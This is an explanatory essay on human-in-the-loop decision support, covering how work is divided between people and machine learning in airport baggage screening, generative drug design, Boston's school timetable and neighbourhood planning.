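# Human-in-the-loop decision support with machine learning in drug development, city planning and security

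## Decision support and the four tasks it divides

In human-in-the-loop decision support, software gives a person predictions, options or drafts, and the person keeps the authority to decide. Drug companies use it to choose which molecules to make, planning departments to draft decisions on applications, and airports to pick out bags for an officer to open. Anyone setting up such a system has to choose which parts of the decision go to the machine and which stay with people.

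A passenger puts a rucksack on the belt at an airport checkpoint. A scanner simpler than most in use today takes X-ray images of it, and software draws a red box around something long, thin and dense. An officer sees the box, pulls the rucksack aside, opens it and takes out a kitchen knife. The passenger is a cook on her way to a job. The officer can take the knife from her, send her back to check it in, or call the police.

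That episode involved four tasks, and the officer did only two of them. The first, *setting the question*, is choosing what the machine is to predict or optimise, and with which data, weights and limits. Long before the rucksack arrived, people had decided that the software should look for weapons and explosives rather than, say, undeclared cash. They had also chosen the images it would learn from and fixed how strong a match had to be before a red box appeared. *Computing* turns the question and the data into an output, which here is a red box and elsewhere may be a number, a ranking or a draft letter. *Checking* is finding out whether a particular output is correct, which the officer did by opening the rucksack. *Evaluation* is judging whether a correct output is good enough to act on, and for what purpose. The red box was correct, since the rucksack contained a blade, but the officer still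 had to decide what to do about a blade in a cook's luggage.

### Checking and evaluation

Checking and evaluating are easier to tell apart in drug development than at a checkpoint, where the same person does both within a minute or two. Suppose a model predicts that a molecule will block a disease-related protein at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, which would make it potent, meaning that it works at a low concentration. Chemists make the molecule, test it and measure 12 nanomolar, close enough to confirm the prediction. But the molecule hardly dissolves in water, the liver breaks it down within minutes, and it also blocks a channel that heart muscle needs to keep its rhythm. The molecule is therefore not worth developing, and further checks of the potency figure would not have revealed that.

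A prediction can also be wrong without changing the decision. If the chemists had measured 40 nanomolar, the model would have been wrong by a factor of four, but the team might still go ahead because 40 is low enough for this disease and everything else about the molecule looks good.

In principle, a fact settles a check, such as whether a bag contains a knife. An evaluation also depends on how people weigh the facts. Two competent project leaders can look at the same measurements and disagree because one puts more weight on side effects and the other on how few treatments the patients have. Checks also vary widely in the time and work they take. Opening a bag takes minutes, while testing a predicted potency requires making the molecule first. Nobody can check a forecast of traffic in a new district twenty years from now before the city has to decide.

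Checking matters so much because engineers now build the software with machine learning. They collect many examples with known contents instead of writing rules for recognising a knife. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those examples well enough. The model generalises to new bags, but it will be wrong about some of them, and programmers usually can't trace the error to a faulty line of code.

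Decision support is narrower than automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. By that definition, the scanner software automates the prediction but not the decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, likewise separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The red box is a prediction. An on-screen message telling the officer to search the bag would be a recommendation, and it would involve some evaluation, because somebody must have decided in advance which predictions justify a search.

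### Hit rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Three figures describe how a detection system performs and how much checking it will create. The counts below are invented, for 100,000 bags.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag with a prohibited item | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless bag | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The *hit rate* is the share of real cases that the system detects, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 4,995 of 99,900, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases examined that are real, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%.

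A hit rate of 90% tempts people to conclude that an alarm is 90% likely to be real. In the table only 90 of 5,085 alarms are real, which is under 2%, or about one in 57. The harmless bags so outnumber the others that even a small fraction of them swamps the real finds. With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

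If one bag in ten held a prohibited item, the same software with the same hit rate and false alarm rate would produce 9,000 real alarms and 4,500 false ones, so two alarms in three would be real. A laboratory test in which half the bags contain weapons therefore gives little idea of how often an officer's alarms will be real at work. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because software that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% of the bags in the table correctly but miss every prohibited item.

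The airport can change these numbers by requiring a stronger match before the software raises an alarm. If this cuts the false alarm rate to 1% and the hit rate to 70%, officers open 1,069 bags instead of 5,085, about one alarm in 15 is real, and 30 prohibited items get through instead of 10. The software cannot compute from the images whether some 4,000 fewer searches justify missing 20 more items. A person has to decide that as part of setting the question, although the effects appear only later, in the workload of the people who check.

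### In, on and over the loop

"Human in the loop" covers several quite different jobs. In machine-learning research, it can also refer to people who label examples or correct a model during training. For a system already in use, the useful distinction is when a person can step in.

A person is *in the loop* if no output takes effect until that person approves it. At the checkpoint, every bag would wait for an officer to release it. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while that person watches and may intervene. The belt would sort the bags into two lanes, and an officer at a screen could stop it. A person *over the loop* sets goals and reviews totals. For example, a security manager would set the alarm threshold and read a monthly summary of searches, finds and delays, without seeing individual bags.

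These positions limit what a person can do about the four tasks. Someone in the loop can check every output, while someone on the loop can check only what they notice in time. The manager over the loop cannot check the cook's rucksack, but is much better placed than the officer to notice that false alarms have doubled since the spring, and can change the threshold. Even someone who can check every output may not do so properly, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output or to miss what it failed to flag. An officer can approve a hundred bags an hour without looking properly at any of them.

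### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The question of which tasks to give to machines predates machine learning. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report by ten specialists on the future of air traffic control, and one chapter ended with a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list and traces its reception. According to the list, people surpassed the machines of the day in detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction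 and calculation, and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. Critics found two faults with it. First, it compares people and machines on the same scale. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable, so the comparison always ends in designing people out. Second, the list treats strengths as fixed. Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that handing a task to a computer changes the remaining work and creates new human weaknesses, often ones the designers did not foresee. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the attempt at a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

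De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory of what designers do in practice. They object, fairly, that theories of human–machine teamwork do not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. But the list has become a poor guide to particular tasks, as they partly concede. They note that by 2011 machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and that under some conditions machines beat people at recognising faces. A scanner that learns from examples to pick out a knife does two of the six things the list reserved for people, perceiving patterns and reasoning inductively.

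A warning elsewhere in the 1951 report has lasted better. Fitts and his co-authors thought people were poor monitors, likely to become bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity, and they doubted that a controller who had not been following the traffic could take over from a failed machine. They advised against the kind of job that an officer on the loop has, and suggested that machines monitor people instead, for instance by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

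In 1957, Licklider tried to log how he spent his time as a researcher. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech over noise, and no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the data and then a few seconds reading off the answer. He acknowledged that he had studied only himself. He proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while computers do the routine work that prepares the way for a decision.

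This is close to the division between setting the question, computing and evaluation, though Licklider thought these tasks overlapped. He had also found from his log, to his embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take, so the effort of computing was already shaping his questions. One of his two main aims was to have computers help formulate problems, where they could reveal flaws in the reasoning before anyone had settled what to ask. He did not think the partnership would last for ever, because machines might in time outdo the human brain at most of its functions. He put the interim at 15 years but allowed that it "may be 10 or 500".

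He expected people to judge what the equipment contributed, but he did not treat checking as a separate task. That made sense for his computers, which he described as very fast and very accurate, and which followed procedures a programmer had written. When a model gets a predictable share of new cases wrong, checking becomes a separate task, and often the largest one left to people.

Later researchers asked how far to automate a function, rather than whether to automate it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short selection at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person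 afterwards, with less obligation to do so at each level. At level 10 it acts without involving anyone. The person is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6 and at most over the loop from level 7 upwards.

Most systems automate some steps heavily and others hardly at all, so a single level of automation describes a whole system poorly. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a decision into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and assigns each its own level. At the checkpoint, the first two levels are high, since the scanner takes the images and the software analyses them with no help from the officer. The level is low for choosing an action, where the software at most suggests a search, and lowest for carrying it out, because the officer opens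 the bag by hand. An airport could buy far better image analysis without automating any more of the choice of action.

The levels describe who may act but not how well anyone checks. An officer who opens every flagged bag works at the same level as one who waves each bag through after a glance. The four stages also begin only when the bag enters the scanner, so they leave out the earlier decisions about what the software will look for and how many missed knives are tolerable.

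## Setting the question in drug design

In drug design, most of the decisions made before the computation starts go into a formula called a *scoring function*. A chemist writes this function to combine several goals into one number, and a generative model, software that proposes new molecules, then searches for molecules with high scores. Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, say this changes the chemist's job from designing molecules to designing the function that rates them. They add that the new job is also hard, and that the design software at the time did not help with it.

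### From a score to a molecule

Sundin and colleagues used REINVENT, an open-source program that represents molecules as text in a notation called SMILES, which writes atoms and bonds as ordinary characters. Ethanol is written CCO, for two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens implied. REINVENT starts with a neural network that has already learned which characters tend to follow others in molecules from ChEMBL, a public database. At this stage the network generates plausible molecules, but not for any particular purpose.

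The purpose comes from a loop. The network writes a batch of molecules, the scoring function gives each one a number between 0 and 1, and a training step makes the high scorers more probable in the next batch. For a molecule x with score s(x), the training pushes the network towards

log p_new(x) = log p_old(x) + λ × s(x),

where p_old is the probability that the original network would write x, and p_new is the probability after training. The first term on the right holds the network close to the chemistry it learned from ChEMBL. The second rewards a high score, and the user sets λ to fix how much the reward counts. Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, used a λ of 128, and 180 when they wanted a score made of several goals to take effect sooner. (Their printed formula has a minus sign before the reward, which would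 make high scorers rarer. The plus sign fits the procedure they describe.) The loop runs for hundreds of steps, and a filter stops the network from collecting reward for endless variations on one molecular core.

People make many choices before the first batch. They pick the disease target, usually a protein that the drug should act on. Both of these studies used DRD2, a dopamine receptor. They also pick the other properties that matter. Nahal and colleagues wanted little activity against hERG, the heart-rhythm channel, and a high score on a standard index of drug-likeness. For each property measured on a scale, people have to set limits. In another experiment, Nahal's team wanted a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat to lie between 2 and 4, so they used a smooth curve that gave values inside that range scores near 1 and values outside it scores near 0. People then choose a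 weight for each property. The DRD2 project used weights of 1 for binding the receptor, 1 for low hERG activity and 0.5 for drug-likeness.

Sundin and colleagues give three reasons why such choices go wrong. Goals conflict; for example, a change that makes a molecule more soluble can also make the body break it down faster. Some goals, such as how easily a laboratory could make the molecule, are hard to measure. And there are far too many relevant properties to optimise them all, so teams pick a few and revise the selection as they go. A property the team leaves out has in effect a weight of zero, and nothing in the loop prevents the generator from making it worse.

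### Two averages, two winners

After a team has agreed on properties, limits and weights, it still has to decide how to combine the property scores into one. REINVENT offers a weighted sum and a weighted product, which are the arithmetic and geometric means when the weights are equal. The scores below are invented.

| | Potency | Solubility | Safety | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
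| Molecule A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Molecule B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A has a higher arithmetic mean than B ((0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.70) but a lower geometric mean (the cube root of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, about 0.66). Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on potency exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 on solubility, however poor the solubility already is. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so halving the solubility score from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers it as much as halving potency from 0.9 to 0.45. A molecule with perfect potency and safety and zero solubility would have an arithmetic mean of 0.67, nearly as high as B's, but a geometric mean of zero.

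No measurement shows which formula is right. A team that expects to fix poor solubility later, by changing how it formulates the tablet, has a reason to let potency make up for it. A team that has lost earlier projects to insoluble molecules may want the formula that penalizes low solubility more. The weights can also change the result. If the team counts potency twice, A again scores higher than B under the geometric mean, by 0.71 to 0.69. A rule that solubility must be at least 0.5 would exclude A under either formula. The generator will produce thousands of molecules like A or like B depending on a setting that a busy user might leave at its default.

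### How a generator exploits a flawed score

Some parts of a scoring function, such as a molecule's weight, are simple arithmetic. Others, such as whether the molecule binds a receptor, are usually another model's predictions, and that model makes mistakes. If it overrates one molecule in a hundred, a generator will produce overrated molecules far more often than random picking would, because they earn the same reward as good ones and each training step makes similar molecules more probable. The search also moves away from the predictor's training examples, into regions where the predictor makes more mistakes.

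Nahal and colleagues measured the effect using a predictor of DRD2 binding trained on only 240 molecules built around two molecular cores, to imitate the limited data of a new project. A second model, which they call the oracle, stood in for laboratory tests and supplied the "true" answers. When the generator had finished, the predictor gave the 500 top-scoring molecules an average of 0.93 and the oracle gave them 0.50, so a team that saw only the predictor's scores would have overestimated its progress.

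One defence is to keep the generator close to known molecules. In the experiment on fat solubility, this gave the smallest prediction errors of all the methods the team tried, but it severely restricted the generator's ability to explore new chemistry, which is the reason for using a generator. The alternative is to show some of the suspicious high-scoring molecules to an expert and retrain the predictor on the answers. In simulations with an artificial chemist, this reduced the errors even when the answers were noisy. However, after falling sharply with each round of answers, the error rose slowly as the generator moved on to molecules that nobody had judged.

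### Learning the score from chemists' answers

Sundin and colleagues tried two ways of inferring the score a chemist has in mind. In the first, the chemist names the properties and weights and roughly guesses the limits. The software then shows molecules one at a time, the chemist answers "good" or "not good", and the software uses Bayes' rule to revise the limits to fit the answers. In a test with a simulated chemist, seven properties and deliberately poor first guesses, about 110 answers were enough to improve the generated molecules.

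The second method predicts a new molecule's rating from the chemist's ratings of similar molecules, so the chemist doesn't have to supply a formula. To choose what to show next, the software randomly draws one version of the score that fits the ratings so far and shows the molecules that rank highest under it. The chemist therefore sees mostly promising molecules, but also enough unexpected ones to correct a wrong start. A real medicinal chemist, one of the co-authors, rated 100 molecules for likely DRD2 activity in each of three runs. Across the three runs, the average activity of the generated molecules, again estimated by an oracle model, rose from 0.18 to 0.52. In one run it rose from 0.33 to 0.85, but in another it did not improve because the ten random molecules the run started from were uninformative.

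Nahal and colleagues also tested the flawed predictor described above with three chemists, all of them co-authors. Each chemist used a slider to judge 50 molecules in each of three rounds. The average oracle score was 0.50 without feedback. With feedback, it was 0.55 for the first chemist, 0.49 for the second and 0.74 for the third. The gap between predictor and oracle shrank for all three, and most for the third, from 0.42 to 0.10.

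The first two chemists answered a different question from the one the team meant to ask. The team wanted a check on the binding prediction, but the screen read "How much would you prioritize this molecule as a DRD2 binder?", and the first chemist rated how attractive the molecule was as a starting point for a drug. The software recorded those answers as facts about DRD2, but they still moved the generator towards molecules that are easier to make. For the third chemist, the team changed the wording to ask how strongly the chemist agreed with the prediction. Nahal and colleagues credit the new wording for the third result, but the third chemist also had more experience in medicinal chemistry than the others, and with one person per condition nobody can separate the two explanations.

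The third chemist's result also depends on the weights. Binding improved, but the score for sparing the heart channel fell from 0.91 to 0.82, a drop too small to be statistically significant here. With the team's weights, the total still rose from 0.68 to 0.77. If the team had weighted the heart channel four times as heavily as binding, the same averages would have produced a slightly lower total.

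Neither team made any of the molecules. The oracles are themselves models, so these experiments show that a few hundred answers can bring a poor predictor closer to a better one. Laboratory tests and, much later, clinical trials would be needed to show whether those answers also help find a working drug.

### Whose judgement goes into the score

A score learned from one chemist reflects that chemist's preferences. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012) modelled individual chemists' selections of small molecular fragments and found that the chemists relied on different properties. One gave the most weight to the number of atoms and preferred larger fragments, while another relied mainly on polarity.

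Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried to capture the intuition that medicinal chemists share. Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis together made more than 5,000 choices between two molecules. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people who give marks tend to anchor on an arbitrary first value. Their model assigns each molecule a hidden score, much like a chess rating, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a chemist will prefer one molecule to the other.

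Before collecting most of the data, the researchers measured agreement in two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists. They used kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Chemists did not always agree with themselves either, as kappa averaged about 0.60 when the same chemist saw the same pair again. Some complained that certain pairs forced a choice between two molecules with obvious defects, and the researchers removed such pairs before the second round.

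Choung and colleagues interpret these figures as moderate agreement, with enough of a pattern for a model to learn, and the model's results support this. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the model reached 0.60 after 1,000 choices and over 0.74 after 5,000, and it was still improving when the data ran out. The learned score also separated approved drugs from computer-generated filler molecules better than the usual drug-likeness index did, though the researchers acknowledge that differences in molecular size may explain much of this. The exploitation problem returned when they connected the score to a generator. The generator produced odd and sometimes invalid molecules once scores went beyond the range seen in training, and the researchers found it useful to cap the score or stop early.

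In the main study, each pair went to only one chemist, and the researchers treated all 35 chemists as a single source of answers. This let them cover far more molecules, but it hides the disagreement they had just measured. If one chemist favours size and another polarity, the model learns a mix of preferences that neither holds. The researchers also kept the question deliberately vague, asking which of two molecules the chemists would follow up in an imaginary early project, with no disease specified. According to Choung and colleagues, Novartis now uses the score in several real projects to filter compounds without manual review. Outside the company, *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* of language models (2025) uses 1,000 of these choices to test whether the models' choices match those of chemists.

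Asking chemists for reasons as well as verdicts would preserve more of what they know. *Metis* (2024), the paper on the interface that Nahal and colleagues used, describes one way to do this: chemists can mark the part of a molecule they consider a liability, and the reward then penalises that part wherever it appears.

### Who picks the next experiment

Laboratories test molecules in batches, and the results of each batch change which ones are worth testing next. Someone has to choose between molecules that look good now and molecules whose results would improve the model most. In *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024 preprint, since published in *Information Systems Research*), He, Hua and colleagues gave the final choice to a person. In every round, their software proposed two lists of 50 peptides (short chains of amino acids). One list held the peptides most likely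 to have all the desired properties, and the other held those the model was least certain about. An expert in therapeutic peptides saw both lists with their scores and picked 50 to test. The results went back into the model before the next round.

The trial ran for 50 rounds, or 2,500 tests, on a pool of 14,000 peptides. Their properties were already in a database, so a "test" meant looking up the answer. The table gives the share of tests that found a peptide with all the wanted properties.

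| Wanted properties | Such peptides in the pool | Expert with model | Best model alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, including anti-cancer | 148 | 2.97% | 1.69% | 1.02% |
| Three, including anti-viral | 109 | 2.57% | 1.59% | 0.68% |
| Six together | 33 | 0.76% | 0.46% | 0.14% |

In the first task, the expert and the model found about 74 of the 148 peptides, and the best fully automatic method found about 42. He and colleagues write that their method at least doubles the efficiency of fully automatic methods, but their figures show gains of 1.6 to 1.8 times. They attribute the gain mainly to the early rounds, when the model has seen almost no data and the expert can already rule out hopeless candidates. The peptides that the expert gets right then become better training data. They also report that the combination beat experts working without the model.

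There are reasons to expect weaker results in practice. The study had only one expert, and she may have recognised some of the peptides because they came from a public database. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions on the same pool, so if she took part in all of them, she could have learned some of the answers. She also had less authority than "final decision" suggests, because she could choose only from the peptides the software proposed. Its two lists could overlap, so each round offered her between 50 and 100 peptides, and with only 50 she had no choice to make. The researchers had set the desired properties, the budget and the length of the lists before she began.

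### Systems that propose their own hypotheses

In all these studies, people decided what to look for. The usual argument that they will continue to do so is that their knowledge is broader. *The Chemical Imitation Game* (2026) argues that an experienced medicinal chemist considers whether a laboratory can make a molecule affordably, whether its mechanism fits the biology and whether it is new enough to patent, and that training data only partly capture these judgements. It acknowledges that newer methods, which combine generators with synthesis planning and property predictors, have begun to narrow the gap. This argument for the human role is fairly weak, because each of these criteria could become a term in a scoring function.

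A better test is a system that gets no scoring function. On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had identified an unusual molecular system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents, copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks on their own, spent 21 hours on the search. They picked out 3,500 enzymes, which were then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind gene-editing tools, and Anthropic suggested that it might belong to a new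 editing mechanism.

Anthropic says its scientists gave the agents only high-level direction. It chose the family of enzymes and the data, and its scientists later ran the laboratory experiments. It left the agents to decide what would make an enzyme interesting, which a scoring function would have specified in advance. This fits fairly well with Licklider's hope that computers would help to formulate problems. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the agents contributed, because Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts.

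Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the credit. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he and his colleagues had studied these enzymes and their associated molecules for four years and had not yet published. For three of those years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings with it in the process. He fears that Anthropic trained later models on this material, in which case Claude may have been drawing on his group's reasoning when it singled out the pattern.

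Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. It had already acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that the link between the enzyme and the repeating pattern was new. Mestre says his group made that link more than a year ago. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

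Mestre's group may well have found the pattern first, and Claude may have found it again independently. The claim that setting the question stays human depends on whether Claude's finding was independent. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, a person supplied part of the hypothesis, and the case is weak evidence of what the agents can do alone. If Anthropic is correct, the agents took 21 hours to single out something that a specialist group had thought worth four years of study. Outsiders can't settle this at present, because Anthropic holds the training records and the Copenhagen findings are unpublished. There is similar doubt about a mathematical result that OpenAI claimed, since a leading mathematician had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution for some time.

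The disputed finding is still only a lead. Nobody has established what the system does or shown that it edits genes, and Anthropic's report has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, told reporters that the results were interesting but preliminary. The agents may have picked out the system as interesting, but people still have to decide whether it deserves more laboratory time and which other projects will have to wait.

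## Setting the question in city planning and security patrols

The chemists in these projects disagreed about what makes a good molecule, but their choices didn't change the chemistry. City planners and police make decisions that other people can react to. Residents may dispute a plan's goal and refuse to live with the result, and an attacker who watches a patrol schedule can pick a target it leaves unguarded.

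### Boston's school timetable

In 2016 Boston's public schools spent $120 million, more than a tenth of their budget, on busing nearly 30,000 pupils. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, gives these figures in a two-part essay that concludes with The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The district saved money by staggering school hours so that one bus could make several trips each morning. Two schools that need ten buses each require 20 if both start at 8:00, but they may be able to share the same ten if one starts at 7:30 and the other at 8:30. Changing one school's start time can therefore change the cost of busing at several others.

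Because the schools affect each other in this way, districts fall back on improvised methods that can be expensive, unfair and bad for pupils' health (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019, *From School Buses to Start Times*). In Boston, most of the earliest starts were at high schools, although research links early starts to health problems in teenagers. Wealthier and whiter schools tended to start later.

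In late 2016 the district began asking residents what they wanted from a new timetable. Officials settled on two broad goals, efficient bus routes and start times that balanced fairness and cost. They also wanted more high schools to start after 8:00, fewer young children to finish after 4:00, and provision for pupils with special needs. According to The Regulatory Review, they told the school committee that these aims took priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

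The district then held a programming contest, which MIT professor Bertsimas won with his doctoral students Delarue and Martin. Their software assigned pupils to stops, linked the stops into routes and allocated buses to the routes. The district used it to cut its fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Goodman puts the saving at $3 million to $5 million a year.

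The new start times could have saved up to $15 million a year, but they would have changed the hours at 105 of the city's 125 schools, according to WBUR (2017). By one measure, the plan was much fairer than the old timetable. Under the old timetable, only 39% of white pupils started between 8:00 and 9:00, the slot most families wanted, and the share in every other group was lower. The plan would have given that slot to about 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group.

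The figures for young children look different. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reported that 10% of white pupils, 27% of Latino pupils and 31% of black pupils started before 8:00, numbers that the superintendent, Tommy Chang, gave while talking about elementary schools. Under the plan, just under half of the elementary pupils in each group would have started that early. If the two sets of figures cover the same pupils, the plan would have equalized early starts by increasing them for every group, including the black and Latino children it was supposed to help. Chang and members of the school committee acknowledged that there was little research on how such early starts affect young children.

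The district published the timetable in December 2017, nine months before it was due to take effect. It moved the start of the day at some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15. The change was two hours or more at 17 of them, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Parents with children at different schools faced as many as three bus schedules. A single mother told the school committee that her five children would finish earlier in the afternoon and that she couldn't afford after-school care. Other parents held signs reading "Students are not widgets", and an online petition against the plan drew nearly 9,000 signatures.

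On 22 December Chang withdrew the new hours. He wrote in a letter, reprinted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the hours had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The teachers' union welcomed the decision, but added that it was hard on families who had looked forward to later high-school starts and on schools whose day still ended after 4:10. The district kept the new bus routes.

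### Two readings of the withdrawal

One reading is that officials asked for the wrong thing. They had considered limiting disruption but ranked it below their other aims. It may have carried no weight in the software, like a property missing from a drug team's scoring function. The published accounts mention nothing in the Boston software that treated a two-hour shift as worse than a ten-minute one. Goodman argues that the team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, accepting a somewhat less equitable result.

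A school district in Kentucky made a cruder version of the same mistake. The company it hired to reduce its bus routes cut them from 730 to 600, and local reports called the result a "transportation disaster". The statistics blog post *AI bus route fail* (2023) questions whether AI was to blame, since fewer routes mean longer ones. If the stops stay the same, each of the 600 routes has to serve about 22% more of them on average, and some will have a much larger increase.

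The other reading is that Boston's objective was right and the families who stood to lose were better organised. Joi Ito of MIT's Media Lab came round to this view. In December 2017 he and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union had written a newspaper article blaming the city's instructions to the algorithm. Ito recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the MIT team then asked to meet them and showed them a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, in a school system where white families make up about 15%. He suggests that families who stood to gain had probably paid less attention. He still thinks the researchers could have added constraints to rule out extreme cases, such as school days ending at 1:30.

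The photograph is weak evidence for the second reading because it shows who came to a meeting, not who objected. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights also opposed the plan. They said it would disrupt jobs and raise childcare costs, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*. Goodman adds that poorer households already had less flexibility. A parent on a fixed shift loses more from the same schedule change than one who can work from home, so distributing start times equally can still harm some families more than others.

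The first reading explains more because it also accounts for the opposition from groups the plan was meant to help, though some privileged families surely were defending an arrangement that favored them. The best test would have been a representative poll on the finished timetable, but none of these accounts mentions one. The district's consultation reached about 10,000 people but dealt mainly with general goals, so parents could agree that teenagers need more sleep without agreeing to put a six-year-old on a bus at 6:30.

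Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on school start times in San Francisco. Lian explains in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that policymakers know the objectives but can't solve the optimisation problem, while researchers have the algorithms but don't know the policy context. The team therefore built an interactive system that policymakers could use while working out what they wanted. The district changed the hours at all 133 of its schools in 2021, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). This suggests that schedules produced with the same kind of mathematics can withstand public scrutiny if officials can revise the question. But San Francisco is only one city, and it may have been under more pressure to change than Boston was, since K-12 Dive had reported efforts to shift start times across California.

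### Laying out a neighbourhood

Planners have to rely more on scores computed in advance because a neighbourhood's layout lasts for decades, whereas a district can reverse a bad timetable within a year. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained software to produce layouts for communities of about four square kilometres. They used reinforcement learning, the same kind of trial-and-reward loop that trained the molecule generators.

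Before the model started, the researchers specified much of the planning task for two real districts of Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen. They kept the existing roads and housing and treated most of the remaining land as vacant. They set how many schools, hospitals, offices and parks the plan must contain, or how much area each use should cover. They also set minimum sizes, such as 10,000 square metres for a school, and a fixed order for placing the facilities, with hospitals and schools early because they depend most on roads. Written rules determined the shape of each plot.

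The model was left to choose where each facility should go. The software represents the community as a network of plots, road segments and junctions, with links between those that touch. At each step, the model picks a vacant plot and a junction beside it, the software places the next facility there, and the network changes accordingly. A layout can take 100 steps with about 4,000 options at each, far too many combinations to try in full. The model receives no reward until the layout is finished. It then receives

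reward = α × service + ecology.

The service score is the share of facility types that residents can reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle, and the ecology score measures the coverage of parks and green space. Both range from 0 to 1. People choose the weight α, which sets how much the service score counts relative to the ecology score. In an invented test community that began with only a basic grid of streets, the model also added roads, which were scored separately.

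Zheng and colleagues produced a service-oriented plan with α = 2 and a green plan with α = 0.5, and also changed the required numbers of facilities and parks. The table shows their two scores for each plan and totals calculated from those scores for three values of α.

| Plan | Service | Ecology | Total, α = 0.5 | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service-oriented | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 2.02 |
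| Green | 0.43 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.75 |

With equal weights the plans are practically tied, and each wins easily under the weight its designers chose for it. The required number of facilities also matters a lot. Raising it from two of each type to four increased the share of residential blocks within 500 metres of a given service from about 30% to about 55% on average. In a real city, the required number depends mostly on the budget.

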